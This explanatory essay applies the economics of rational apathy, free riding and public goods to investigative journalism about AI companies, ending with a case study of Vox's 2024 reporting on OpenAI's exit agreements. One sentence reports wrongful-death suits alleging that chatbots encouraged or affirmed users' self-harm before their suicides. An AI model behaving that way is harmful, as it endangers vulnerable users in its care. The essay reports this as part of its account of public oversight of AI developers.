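# Investigative journalism as a subsidized monitor of AI companies

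## Why do so few people check on AI companies themselves?

Investigative journalism is original reporting that reveals matters of public importance that someone wants to keep hidden. Reporters who investigate artificial intelligence (AI) companies act as monitors. A monitor is anyone who gathers information on how a company behaves and can create consequences for misconduct by revealing it or acting on it. Much of what the public knows about conduct inside AI companies comes from reporters, and most people who benefit from that knowledge neither paid for it nor thought to look for it themselves. Economists have an explanation for this that predates AI companies.

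The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five are American: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades these five in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), along with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

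### What outsiders cannot see

Frontier developers publish a fair amount about their models, but they choose what to include. Before a release, a company tests whether the model could do things like help someone carry out a cyberattack, and it may invite outside testers to do the same. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a questionnaire about such practices, and five replied. OpenAI answered that results from before release fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need its approval, and that it has the final say over the document it publishes with each model. Google DeepMind also writes its own summaries and has the final say over them. Still, one outside tester, METR, published its findings on an OpenAI model after the company had reviewed them, and noted that the review had not changed its conclusions.

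Safety staffing is even harder to determine. When asked roughly how many full-time technical staff work on safety research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no number, while Z.ai said ten or more. These answers don't show whether a company has doubled or halved its safety staff.

Outsiders also see little of AI companies' contracts with employees. At least one company replied that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, though not reports made internally or to regulators. The index's reviewers also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, in which a person promises not to criticize a company. A reporter had to uncover the terms that OpenAI once set for departing staff. Disputes among a company's leaders are probably the hardest for outsiders to see, since they happen in meetings and private messages that nobody has a reason to publish.

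*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Revised indicators and the addition of new companies may explain some of the drop, but OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, and Anthropic's and Google's also fell. The largest American developers ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid ranking near the bottom but have little to gain from ranking near the top.

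The law fills only part of the gap. In June 2024, a group that included current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The California Assembly quotes the letter in its analysis of a bill that predates SB 53. SB 53, which California passed the following year, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, but they may redact parts of it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers need to disclose less about models they use only internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but through a confidential channel. Lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements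 before it passed, according to the list of amendments in the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

### When checking is not worth the trouble

Checking on an AI company would take a member of the public a lot of work, and even more if the company wanted to hide something. The transparency index took its team a year, even though the companies mostly cooperated and the information was mostly public or volunteered. AI agents helped the researchers find documents, but people still had to review every item.

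The standard explanation of why people don't bother to check comes from the study of voting. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) argued that a sensible voter would spend very little on learning which party to choose. Knowing the right answer brings a voter nothing unless that one vote decides the election, and in a large electorate it almost never does. His book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, which the article previews, describes the single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes", in a passage reproduced by the economics blogger DBx (2017). Downs thought voters were responding sensibly to their situation, not being lazy or unpatriotic.

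Staying uninformed because the cost of finding out exceeds what one person can expect to gain from knowing is *rational apathy*. In symbols, checking on a company pays for an individual only if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that this person's effort changes the outcome, b is the person's own benefit if it does, and c is the cost of the effort. With AI companies all three tend to come out badly. An outsider must find the hidden fact, prove it, and get someone with power to care, so p is tiny. The benefit of better conduct spreads over everyone who uses the product or lives with its effects, which leaves each person a small b. And c is weeks of unpaid work.

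In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI company has 10 million users and keeps their private conversations for longer than it promised. If this came out, the company would stop, which would be worth $20 to each user. One user spends 20 hours investigating. At $25 an hour, c is $500. The chance that an amateur uncovers the practice and forces a change is 1 in 100,000, so p × b is two hundredths of a cent, against a cost of $500. Even if p were 1, the user would give up $500 worth of time to gain $20.

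Ending the practice is worth N × b, or $200 million, to all N users together. If a professional investigation has a total cost C of $250,000 and a one-in-ten chance of success, its expected gain is $20 million, eighty times its cost. Split among the users, that cost would be two and a half cents each. The users as a group should want the investigation very much, but no single user has a reason to start it.

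Shareholders are a useful test of whether people behave this way, since they own part of the company and have a formal say in it. Kastiel and Nili (2016), in *In Search of the "Absent" Shareholders*, report that individual investors voted only about 30% of their shares at annual meetings in 2013. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, the share of votes not cast rose from 15.2% in 2008 to 21.7% in 2015. Much of that rise came from new stock-exchange rules that stopped brokers from voting for clients who had sent no instructions. Those brokers' votes had hidden the clients' apathy. These figures cover voting, which takes far less effort than an investigation, and they don't show whether shareholders decided voting wasn't worth the effort or were uninterested. Still, if owners rarely bother to vote, it would be odd to expect a chatbot's users to look for its maker's test results.

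Caring about others gives people a reason to check on AI companies themselves, but a stronger reason to pay someone who is good at checking. Someone who gave all 10 million users equal weight would compare the $500 with p × N × b, which is $2,000 in the example, and might well investigate. But if the amount of investigation is proportional to the money spent, the same $500 would pay for one five-hundredth of the professional effort, and so for $40,000 of expected gain.

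The argument from self-interest also has exceptions. Downs allowed that a rational person might become well informed because they enjoy it, because they believe the election will be very close, or because they need the information to sway voters or lobby the government. AI companies also attract hobbyists and lobbyists, and some people have far more than $20 at stake. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. For a bereaved family, b is enormous, and even a slim chance of an answer can justify years in court. But such people usually come forward after the harm, and they investigate only what harmed them.

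### Leaving it to others

Even at two and a half cents each, the 10 million users don't pay for the investigation, because a user who keeps the money gets the same result. Either enough others pay and the investigation goes ahead anyway, or too few do and one more contribution won't make up the difference. Benefiting from a good that others pay for, without contributing, is called *free riding*.

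The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces an early version of the idea to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbors can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the first book-length study of the problem, Mancur Olson argued that it worsens as a group grows, and that small, tightly organized interests therefore tend to prevail over large, loosely connected ones. The handful of AI companies are a small, organized interest, and their users are a large, loosely connected one.

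According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem can end in two ways. Either nobody produces the good, or a few people produce it and everyone else benefits without contributing. With AI companies, presumably some misconduct is never investigated, while some is exposed by a newspaper to the benefit of millions of people who have never bought a copy. Experiments support Hume's hunch that cooperation is harder in larger groups. People do contribute to shared goods out of decency or concern for their reputation, but this motive weakens as groups grow, and people also don't want to be the only ones contributing.

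Governments solve many problems of this kind by force, as when they tax everyone to pay for national defense. Downs considered compulsion as a remedy for ignorance and rejected it, because no government can force people to be well informed or even say how much they ought to know. A state can use taxes to pay inspectors, or order companies to disclose information, as California has, but the public learns nothing from what the state keeps confidential.

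Even an apathetic public picks up what Downs called "free" information, from conversation, the radio or a newspaper in a barber shop. He noted that people with a cause to advance have good reason to supply this information, and that they supply only the facts that favor them. AI companies have every reason to talk about themselves, but what they say is a poor guide to what they do. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from what their companies did commercially and in legislative debates.

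### One investigator for everyone

Information about misconduct is a *public good*, which means that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid for it. If a reporter establishes that a company hid a failed safety test, a million people can learn it as easily as one.

News sites have difficulty keeping people who don't pay from benefiting from their reporting. A paywall restricts access to the article but doesn't stop others from repeating its facts. The Stanford economist James Hamilton, who wrote *Democracy's Detectives*, a 2016 book on the economics of investigative reporting, pointed out to ProMarket, an economics publication, that American law does not let anyone copyright a fact. A competitor can repeat within five minutes what a reporter spent six months finding out. People who read neither version still benefit if the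 company changes its behavior.

These same features make a single specialist much cheaper than a crowd. If all 10 million users in the invented example did their own $500 investigation, they would spend $5 billion to fix a problem worth $200 million. Most of that money would go on rediscovering facts that need to be found only once. The specialist also gets better with practice and can use the knowledge and sources from one story in the next. An employee with something to reveal needs to know of only one reporter to call. A reporter also has an audience, which raises p as well as lowering the cost per discovery.

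The invented C of $250,000 is roughly what such work has cost in practice. Hamilton told ProMarket that the Raleigh *News & Observer*, a regional newspaper in North Carolina, could manage three deep investigations a year at $200,000 to $250,000 each, and that the average entry in the main American contest for investigative reporting took six months of work. Hamilton also said that a finding doesn't have to reach everybody to have an effect. It can be enough that an official reads it and acts, perhaps for fear that a wider public will hear of it next. This matters a great deal for rational apathy, because it means most people can continue to ignore the subject and still be better off.

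Reporters, regulators, auditors, investors, employees and outside researchers all monitor AI companies, but news organizations differ in how they are funded. A *subsidized monitor* is one whose costs fall mainly on people other than those who benefit. Investigative journalism is subsidized in this sense, even without government money, because subscribers, advertisers, owners and donors pay reporters' salaries for their own reasons, while most of the people who benefit pay nothing.

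Hamilton's example for ProMarket was a Los Angeles television station that exposed poor hygiene in restaurants. The county then made restaurants display their inspection grades, and two economists later found that fewer people were going to the hospital with stomach illnesses. The diners who stayed well did not know that the station's reporting had helped them, and the station had no way to charge them for it.

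## Why does a news organization pay for scrutiny that others use for free?

The Los Angeles television station paid for its restaurant investigation anyway. News organizations regularly pay for such work, though less often than would be best for the public. Hamilton's *Democracy's Detectives* offers an explanation of why they do so and why they don't do it more.

Hamilton told the American Press Institute, an industry nonprofit, that investigative reporting is expensive, scarce and often opposed. Since the work is original, a news organization has to pay for nearly all of it before it has anything to publish. Economists call this a *fixed cost* because it doesn't depend on how many people read the story. Newspapers with more readers have a lower cost per reader, and they seem to do more investigations, according to *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017),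 an interview with Hamilton in the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

Secrecy also makes investigative reporting more expensive. People promoting a film or a sporting event want to talk to reporters, as Hamilton pointed out to ProMarket, while an agency with a failure to hide can stall them for months. AI companies may be even harder to investigate. *Where Did All the Investigative Journalism Go?*, Reason's review of Hamilton's book, points out that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets reporters request federal records, covers only the executive branch. A reporter might use it to get an AI company's letters to a federal agency, but not the company's internal messages.

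Even costly investigations often change little. Hamilton analyzed about 12,000 stories that reporters entered between 1979 and 2010 in a contest run by Investigative Reporters and Editors, a professional association. According to CJR, nearly 15% of the entries had led to an investigation by someone else, 6% to resignations, 4% to indictments, 3% to firings and slightly more than 1% to a new law. Some effects may have come after the contest, but reporters entered stories they thought were good enough, so the typical investigation probably achieves less.

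### What one investigation cost and returned

Hamilton's best-known example is a five-part series on police shootings that *The Washington Post* published in November 1998. It began when a database specialist at the paper noticed that an FBI report on homicides had no figures for justifiable killings by Washington's police. No reliable count existed elsewhere, so the reporters built one from court records, police reports and legal settlements. They found that the city's police had shot and killed more people per resident in the 1990s than the police of any other large American city, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post*, a page that reprints parts of the series. The department's records omitted about a third of the deaths between 1994 and 1997.

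In an article for Nieman Reports, a magazine about journalism, Hamilton compared the cost of the series with its benefits. At least nine people worked on it over about eight months, which Hamilton estimates cost the paper $487,000 in 2013 dollars. Afterwards the police chief, Charles Ramsey, tightened the rules on shooting at unarmed people in cars and added 100,000 hours of training in the use of force, at a cost of $4.195 million. Police killed 12 people in 1998 and four in 1999. Hamilton counts the difference as eight deaths averted and values each at $9.2 million:

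8 × $9.2 million = $73.6 million in benefits

$73.6 million − $4.195 million = $69.4 million after training costs

$69.4 million ÷ $487,000 = about $143 per dollar of reporting

That is the return in the first year alone, and it leaves out things like medical costs and grief.

The $9.2 million is the value of a *statistical life*, which economists use to add up small reductions in risk across many people. Suppose 100,000 workers each take a job with an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death, and each wants $92 more in pay. On average, one of them will die from the added risk, and the extra pay totals $9.2 million, so economists value preventing one death at that amount. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $9.2 million for 2013, the figure Hamilton uses, and $14.2 million for 2025.

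In *How Much is Investigative Journalism Worth?* (Green-Barber, 2016), Hamilton defended this method on the grounds that the numbers come from choices people make about risky jobs and safer cars. He also conceded that such prices reflect today's distribution of income. People at risk of being shot by the police never agreed to that risk in exchange for higher pay, so the figure fits them less well than it fits a construction worker. Even so, federal regulators use this kind of figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

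### Did the stories cause the fall?

The count of eight is the weakest step, since Hamilton credits the series with the entire fall in deaths between 1998 and 1999. He does so partly because the police department acknowledged changing its policies in response.

An unusually high count in 1998 doesn't explain much of the fall. The *Post* confirmed 43 fatal shootings from 1994 to 1997, or about 11 a year, so the 12 in 1998 were close to normal. Deaths also stayed low, with one in 2000 and two to five a year for some years after that, according to The Chicago Reporter, a local investigative outlet. *The Durability of Police Reform* (2016), from the Office of the District of Columbia Auditor, gives slightly different numbers (11 deaths in 1998, four in 1999 and two in 2000), which would lower the return to about $124 per dollar.

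But reform had already started. Ramsey became chief in April 1998, seven months before the series ran, and the *Post* itself reported that his changes to firearms training had already brought significant improvements, according to police officials. He announced a new use-of-force policy two days before the first article appeared. By then the paper's reporters had been working on the subject for eight months and had interviewed him, so the policy may have been a response to stories he knew were coming. It may also have been what a new chief would have done anyway.

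In January 1999, Ramsey and the mayor invited the Justice Department to review the police's use of force. The request followed the series, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which collects records of civil rights cases. Federal pressure could also explain the fall, but if the series prompted the request, the *Post* deserves part of the credit for any lives that pressure saved.

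Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the reporting, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the reporting's share were much smaller than assumed. If the series averted four deaths instead of eight, and the full cost of the training were still counted, the return would be about $67 per dollar. With one death averted, it would be about $10. The reporting and training together would break even at just over half of one expected death averted.

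A bigger problem is using this case to judge investigative reporting in general. Hamilton chose a series that won the Pulitzer Prize and had an effect that could be counted in lives. Most investigations have no such result. Still, if 50 investigations cost about the same, and one did as well as Hamilton's figures suggest this series did while the other 49 achieved nothing, the public would get back nearly three dollars for every dollar spent.

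### When a story pays its way

None of that $69.4 million went to the *Post*. A news organization that has to cover its costs will run an investigation only if

R + V + S ≥ C

where R is the revenue the story adds, V is what it does for the outlet's reputation (and so for later sales), S is any subsidy and C is the cost. An editor has to decide before knowing whether there is a story at all, so each of these is a guess at an average. The public would want the investigation whenever B > C, where B is the expected benefit to everyone. The stories that go unwritten, though they would be worth writing, are those for which

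B > C > R + V + S

The invented example of an AI company that keeps users' conversations too long falls into this gap. The investigation cost $250,000, with a one-in-ten chance of success and an expected benefit of $20 million. If success would bring in $300,000 from new subscribers, R is $30,000 on average. If V is another $20,000, the editor is $200,000 short. The $20 million doesn't cover the shortfall because almost none of it reaches the newspaper.

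Hamilton found a gap of this kind at the Raleigh *News & Observer*. In 2008 the paper reported that 580 people on probation in North Carolina had been convicted of killing someone since 2000. The series cost $216,500, and Hamilton estimates that in the first full year of reforms it returned $287 in net benefits for each dollar spent. This estimate also relies on a weak assumption, that the series caused the fall from 15% to 12% in the share of murders committed by people on probation. The whole state benefited, but only 6% of its households paid for the printed paper. If the *News & Observer* had captured a tenth of those benefits, it could have hired more than 90 reporters, Hamilton told the American Press Institute. It would have needed about a third of 1% of the benefits to cover the cost of the series.

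Even a story that passes the test can lose out to one that earns more. A newsroom has a limited number of reporters, and two who might spend a year examining one company's records could instead each write several short articles a week. Hamilton told CJR that repeating a story is always cheaper than finding one.

It is hard to know how much the public loses this way, because an investigation that never started leaves nothing to measure. Hamilton suggested to Green-Barber that a newsroom could list the ideas it almost funded, wait several years, and compare what happened in those cases with what happened in the ones it investigated. He once proposed this to a new nonprofit, but its editor replied that they would probably be too busy to keep the list.

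### The price of a long investigation

A rough estimate shows how large C can get for an AI company. Suppose two reporters spend 18 months on one investigation. American reporters and news analysts earned an average of $101,430 a year as of May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. ConcourseNY's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalist*, which draws on state and federal labor data, gives a median of $106,628 for New York State. The estimate below uses the New York figure for the reporters' pay, and everything else in it is an assumption.

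| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two reporters | 18 months at $106,628 a year each | $320,000 |
| Editor | A quarter of their time for 18 months, at $150,000 a year | $56,000 |
| Fact-checker | Three months at $80,000 a year | $20,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | 30% of the pay above | $119,000 |
| Legal review | 100 hours at $600 | $60,000 |
| Travel, records and secure equipment | Lump sum | $40,000 |
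| **Total** | | **$615,000** |

The estimate depends most on the reporters' time. If the two could spend half of it on other stories, the total would fall to about $410,000. If they earned $200,000 each, as well-known investigative reporters might, it would rise to about $980,000. The estimate also assumes that the investigation produces a publishable story. If one in three such projects didn't, each published story would cost about $920,000 with the failures included, and a lawsuit could add much more.

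To recover $615,000 from readers alone, the outlet would need about 3,100 people to subscribe because of this one story, if each paid $100 a year and stayed for two years. The investigation could justify the same cost to the public much more easily. At the Transportation Department's 2025 value for a statistical life, it would need only a 1-in-23 chance of preventing a single death.

### What fills the gap

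News organizations pay for investigations partly because exclusive stories bring in readers. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) analyzed everything the main French news outlets published online in 2013. A quarter of news stories appeared at another outlet within four minutes, and only about a third of the text was original. Outlets that copied from a competitor rarely named it. But readers seemed to prefer the original. Cagé and colleagues estimate, partly from how often people shared articles on social media, that original text got between 45% and 61% of the reading.

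This is partly good news for publishers. Roughly half the audience still went to copies, and the study counts any new wording as original, including plenty that took no investigating. It also measures reading, not revenue. The original did well partly because copies were incomplete. An outlet that copied an article reproduced about 9% of it on average. This suggests that the AI stories that sell subscriptions are those that lose a lot in a short summary, such as leaked messages among executives or a long account from inside a company. The news that a company skipped a safety test fits in one sentence, and a reader who has seen that sentence elsewhere has little reason to pay for the rest.

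Some subscribers will pay far more than others. Hamilton told ProMarket that people want information as consumers, workers, an audience and voters, and that the market serves them badly only as voters. One former Federal Reserve official sells a newsletter for $100,000 a year to people who need the information for their work. Investors in AI companies, and businesses that rely on those companies, also have good reason to pay for reporting on revenue, computing contracts and executives who are about to leave. They would pay to learn of a flawed safety test if it threatened a product launch. But at those prices, the public may never see the reporting.

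Prizes motivate reporters more than they motivate publishers. Winning one can bring a raise or a better job, and Pulitzer winners go on to publish more books than finalists do, according to Hamilton's interview with Green-Barber. He said that beat reporters often work nights and weekends on their own investigations. This lowers C for the employer because the reporter donates some of the labor in the hope of a later reward. Prizes probably favor AI stories with identifiable victims and a clear outcome, such as a resignation. They give reporters less reason to check two years later whether the company kept its promise to improve.

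The largest subsidy has traditionally come from the newspaper itself, through a *cross-subsidy*, which pays for unprofitable reporting with money earned or given for something else. A reader who buys the paper for the sports pages or the recipes also helps pay for the investigations. Advertisers paid even more. Hamilton told ProMarket that newspapers once got about 80% of their revenue from advertising, much of it from classified ads that have since disappeared. Reason notes that the subsidy shrank along with profits.

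Bundling is the commercial arrangement that best supports dull but important stories. As long as the bundle as a whole makes money, an editor can have a reporter spend six months investigating how an AI company tests its models without showing that the article will sell subscriptions. But this depends on the editor's judgment and on having a profit to spend. A long technical investigation is also easy to cut, since few readers will notice its absence.

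Some owners accept lower profits because they get satisfaction from owning something they value, which economists call *psychic income*. Hamilton told ProMarket about a study which found that, in the 1980s, individuals or families were the predominant owners in two American industries, sports teams and the media. Papers associated with family ownership, including *The New York Times* and *The Seattle Times*, have strong records of winning investigative awards. An owner who enjoys being important may like a confrontation with a famous AI executive, and one with a sense of public duty may pay for reporting on safety testing that few people read. Either might be less keen on an investigation that touches their own business.

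Donors come closest to paying for B itself. Richard Tofel of ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, found that it was producing eight to ten significant policy changes a year on an annual budget of around $10 million, Hamilton told the American Press Institute. That is $1 million or a little more per change, which a donor can compare with what the same money would do elsewhere. The comparison depends on ProPublica's own judgment of which changes were significant and which ones its reporting caused.

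A donor may be the best source of funding for a story about a flawed test method, because the story needs few readers if they include the regulator who can demand a better test. But donors who want visible results may pass over problems that have no obvious remedy, and reporters can't easily promise a result before they know what they will find. Hamilton also found that people who gave $500 or more to three nonprofit news sites tended to be politically active and had donated in federal elections, so donations may follow the political concerns of a fairly small group.

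### A boardroom fight or a flawed test

Most outlets want people to read their stories, no matter who pays for the reporting. Hamilton told ProMarket that some people follow public affairs out of duty and about 1% of Americans find them as entertaining as sport, but everyone else has to be drawn in by conflict and scandal.

Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2008), in *Media versus Special Interests*, argue that news outlets overcome rational apathy by making facts entertaining enough that people will spend time on them. Readers come for the entertainment and learn something about policy. In their example, this works better for the safety of drinking water, which makes a good story, than for pension plan rules, which usually don't. Dyck and colleagues therefore expect organized interests to get their way more often on dull subjects.

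A fight in an AI company's boardroom has famous people, a winner and a loser, and new developments every few hours. It also matters to the public, since the outcome may decide who controls a powerful technology. A flawed test method has none of that drama, though it could easily do more harm. Suppose a company checks whether its model will help with a cyberattack by asking for help outright, when a real attacker would split the task into harmless-looking pieces. The model passes and the company releases it. To explain the flaw, a reporter needs several paragraphs about testing before anything happens in the story, and then has to persuade an editor that readers will get through them.

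Dyck and colleagues also argue that profit-seeking outlets favor the readers they are most likely to lose, who tend to be poorer, and so side with consumers over producers. If that holds for AI, reporters have more reason to write about a chatbot that harmed its users than about a technical dispute between a company and its outside testers.

A personal story can make a news organization more likely to report a technical one. Hamilton's example, in another interview with ProMarket, is *The Boston Globe*'s investigation of sexual abuse by Catholic priests. Showing how the archdiocese had failed took data analysis and extensive digging, but the human side made the paper more likely to tell the story. A reporter with evidence of a bad safety test would do well to find the engineer who objected to it, or a family that it failed to protect. Without such a person, the story may not be published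 until there is a disaster. Dyck and colleagues say that even pension rules become news when a big enough plan collapses.

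## How did reporters expose OpenAI's exit agreements?

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, wrote two articles about the exit agreements that OpenAI gave departing employees. The articles led the company to apologize and start releasing people from the agreements within a week. The story had more human interest than most stories about employment contracts, because two leaders of OpenAI's safety work had just resigned and former employees were saying almost nothing about the company.

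### What departing employees had to sign

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on May 17, Piper (2024) reported a reason for the silence. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, which barred them from disparaging the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated its confidentiality clause. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their *vested equity*, the company shares or share-like units they had already earned. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

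Business Insider explained that workers at startups often accept lower starting salaries in return for equity. They think of vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already been paid. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but Piper reported that it was uncommon to enforce one by putting vested equity at risk.

Piper's second article, which Vox published on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, if they wanted to keep their vested units. But in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative insisted on the seven days. Another representative warned a second person that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that the company was just doing things by the book. Piper asked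 four experts in employment and labor law about this. One, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual."

Most people signed. When one refused and went to a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, to exclude him from future *tender offers*, the occasional share sales that the company arranges. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so employees can usually sell them only at these sales. Someone excluded from all of them might own shares worth millions of dollars and be unable to sell any.

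### What the executives had signed

After the first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company said this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When Piper asked whether it was a change, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

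On May 18, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology. He repeated the company had never taken back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about canceling it. He called this one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said the company was already changing the paperwork.

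The second article compared this statement with the signatures on the documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then the vice president for personnel, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023, for the holding company that handled employees' equity. Under those documents, people who left without signing a release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero, and it alone decided who could sell in a tender offer. Piper recalled in Vox that she scrolled to the last page to see who had set this up and found Altman's signature there three times.

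The documents show that Altman formally approved the powers behind the threat, and that other senior executives signed the threat itself. Altman may not have noticed these clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused.

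In a message to employees that someone leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. So by the company's account, some managers knew of the problem in April, but OpenAI did not publicly promise to leave people's equity alone until Vox had published the terms.

OpenAI's claim that it never took back vested equity may well be true. The closest counterexample is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who said publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing. OpenAI later told former employees that it had canceled nobody's units, whether or not they had signed, so by its account he still owned his. But the threat could work without being carried out, because if everyone who signed stayed quiet, the company would have no reason to cancel anything. OpenAI could also have blocked people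 from selling their equity without taking it back. Asked about that, OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but it did not say whether people who refused to sign could sell at all.

### Would the terms have held up in court?

There were at least two reasons to doubt it. First, under ordinary contract law, a promise is usually binding only if the other side gives something in return, known as *consideration*. OpenAI offered to let people keep their vested equity in exchange for lifelong silence. If they already owned it, they were getting nothing new. OpenAI could have answered that the holding company's documents had always made the equity conditional, so keeping it was a real benefit. Employees might then have replied that nobody had told them about the condition when they accepted equity as part of their pay.

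The second reason is federal law. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible violations of securities law to it. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm representing one or more anonymous whistleblowers, lists four alleged violations:

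- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves broke the law.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The firm's lawyer, Stephen M. Kohn, called these clear violations of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation, and possibly of obstruction of justice laws (Kohn, 2024, *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*). Kohn was arguing for a client, but the SEC had already penalized companies over similar wording. It penalized the contractor KBR in 2015, even though KBR agreed to fix its agreements.

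The federal argument would have been less help to someone who wanted to talk to a reporter, because it concerns reports to the government. A clause might be illegal for keeping people from going to the SEC and still leave them at risk if they went to Vox.

Even terms that a court would probably reject can keep people quiet. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested equity, and a lawyer puts the chance of winning in court at 90%. The 10% chance of losing is still an expected loss of $200,000, and a lawsuit could be expensive and take years. Meanwhile, the company would decide who could sell shares. Some people had only a week to find a lawyer who could estimate their chances. They also couldn't safely ask former colleagues what they had done, because the agreement itself was secret.

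### One former employee's calculation

Former employees already knew the terms, so rational apathy doesn't explain why they stayed quiet. Their c was the risk of losing their equity, not the effort of learning the terms. The table below compares a former employee who reveals the terms alone and by name with one of five people who each speak to a reporter in confidence. All the numbers are invented, and they assume that being free to criticize OpenAI is worth $10,000 to each former employee.

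| | Alone, by name | One of five confidential sources |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance that OpenAI identifies the person | 100% | 2% |
| Chance that it then takes the equity or blocks its sale | 25% | 25% |
| **Expected loss** | **$500,000** | **$10,000** |
| How much the person adds to the chance of ending the policy | 50 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
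| **Expected gain to the person** | **$5,000** | **$1,600** |
| **Shortfall** | **$495,000** | **$8,400** |

Former employees as a group would want someone to speak. If there were 500 of them, ending the policy would be worth $5 million to the group, so a 50% chance of ending it would be worth $2.5 million, five times the lone speaker's expected loss. They could have covered that loss by paying $1,000 each, in return for an expected $5,000 each. But to arrange this they would have had to tell one another about the agreement, which it forbade. The secrecy clause made it harder for former employees to cooperate, as well as hiding the terms from the public.

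Talking to a reporter mainly lowers the source's risk, because the company can't easily tell who leaked a form if hundreds of people received nearly the same one. A story with several sources is also harder to deny, so the chance of success in the table is 80% for the five together, up from 50% for one person alone. But each source adds only a fifth of that and is tempted to leave the job to the other four. A purely selfish person still wouldn't gain by talking to the reporter, but doing what seems right now costs $8,400 instead of $495,000, and many more people would be willing to pay that.

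Piper's evidence seems to have come from several people. Separation letters went to departing employees, while Kwon's message went to the staff, so one source may not have had both. Vox credited former employees with providing the holding company's documents. Some of this material was riskier to share than the rest. OpenAI could presumably guess the identity of the man it had threatened to shut out of tender offers, because it would have sent that letter to few people.

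Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement. Because he had never promised to keep it secret, he was freer to talk about it than colleagues who had signed.

Vox paid for Piper's time, and the former employees who benefited owed Vox nothing. They depended on an outsider to gather the documents because each had signed separately and few knew what the others had received.

### Did OpenAI release everyone?

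As the second article came out, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed. It wrote to former employees the next day. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company said in the message that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement."

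Bloomberg reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Such clauses are probably more common when senior people negotiate their departures, so the exception may cover some of the people who know most about how OpenAI is run.

Outsiders had trouble checking how many people OpenAI had released, because those still bound by the old terms could not safely say so. A week later, a writer called aysja proposed a partial solution in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Some companies publish a statement that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data, and delete it if they receive one, so readers can infer that a demand arrived. Former OpenAI employees could similarly announce that they were free to speak, which would draw attention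 to those who didn't. Few had done so by then, but that is weak evidence that the rest were still bound, since many people who are free to speak would rather not make a public statement about a former employer.

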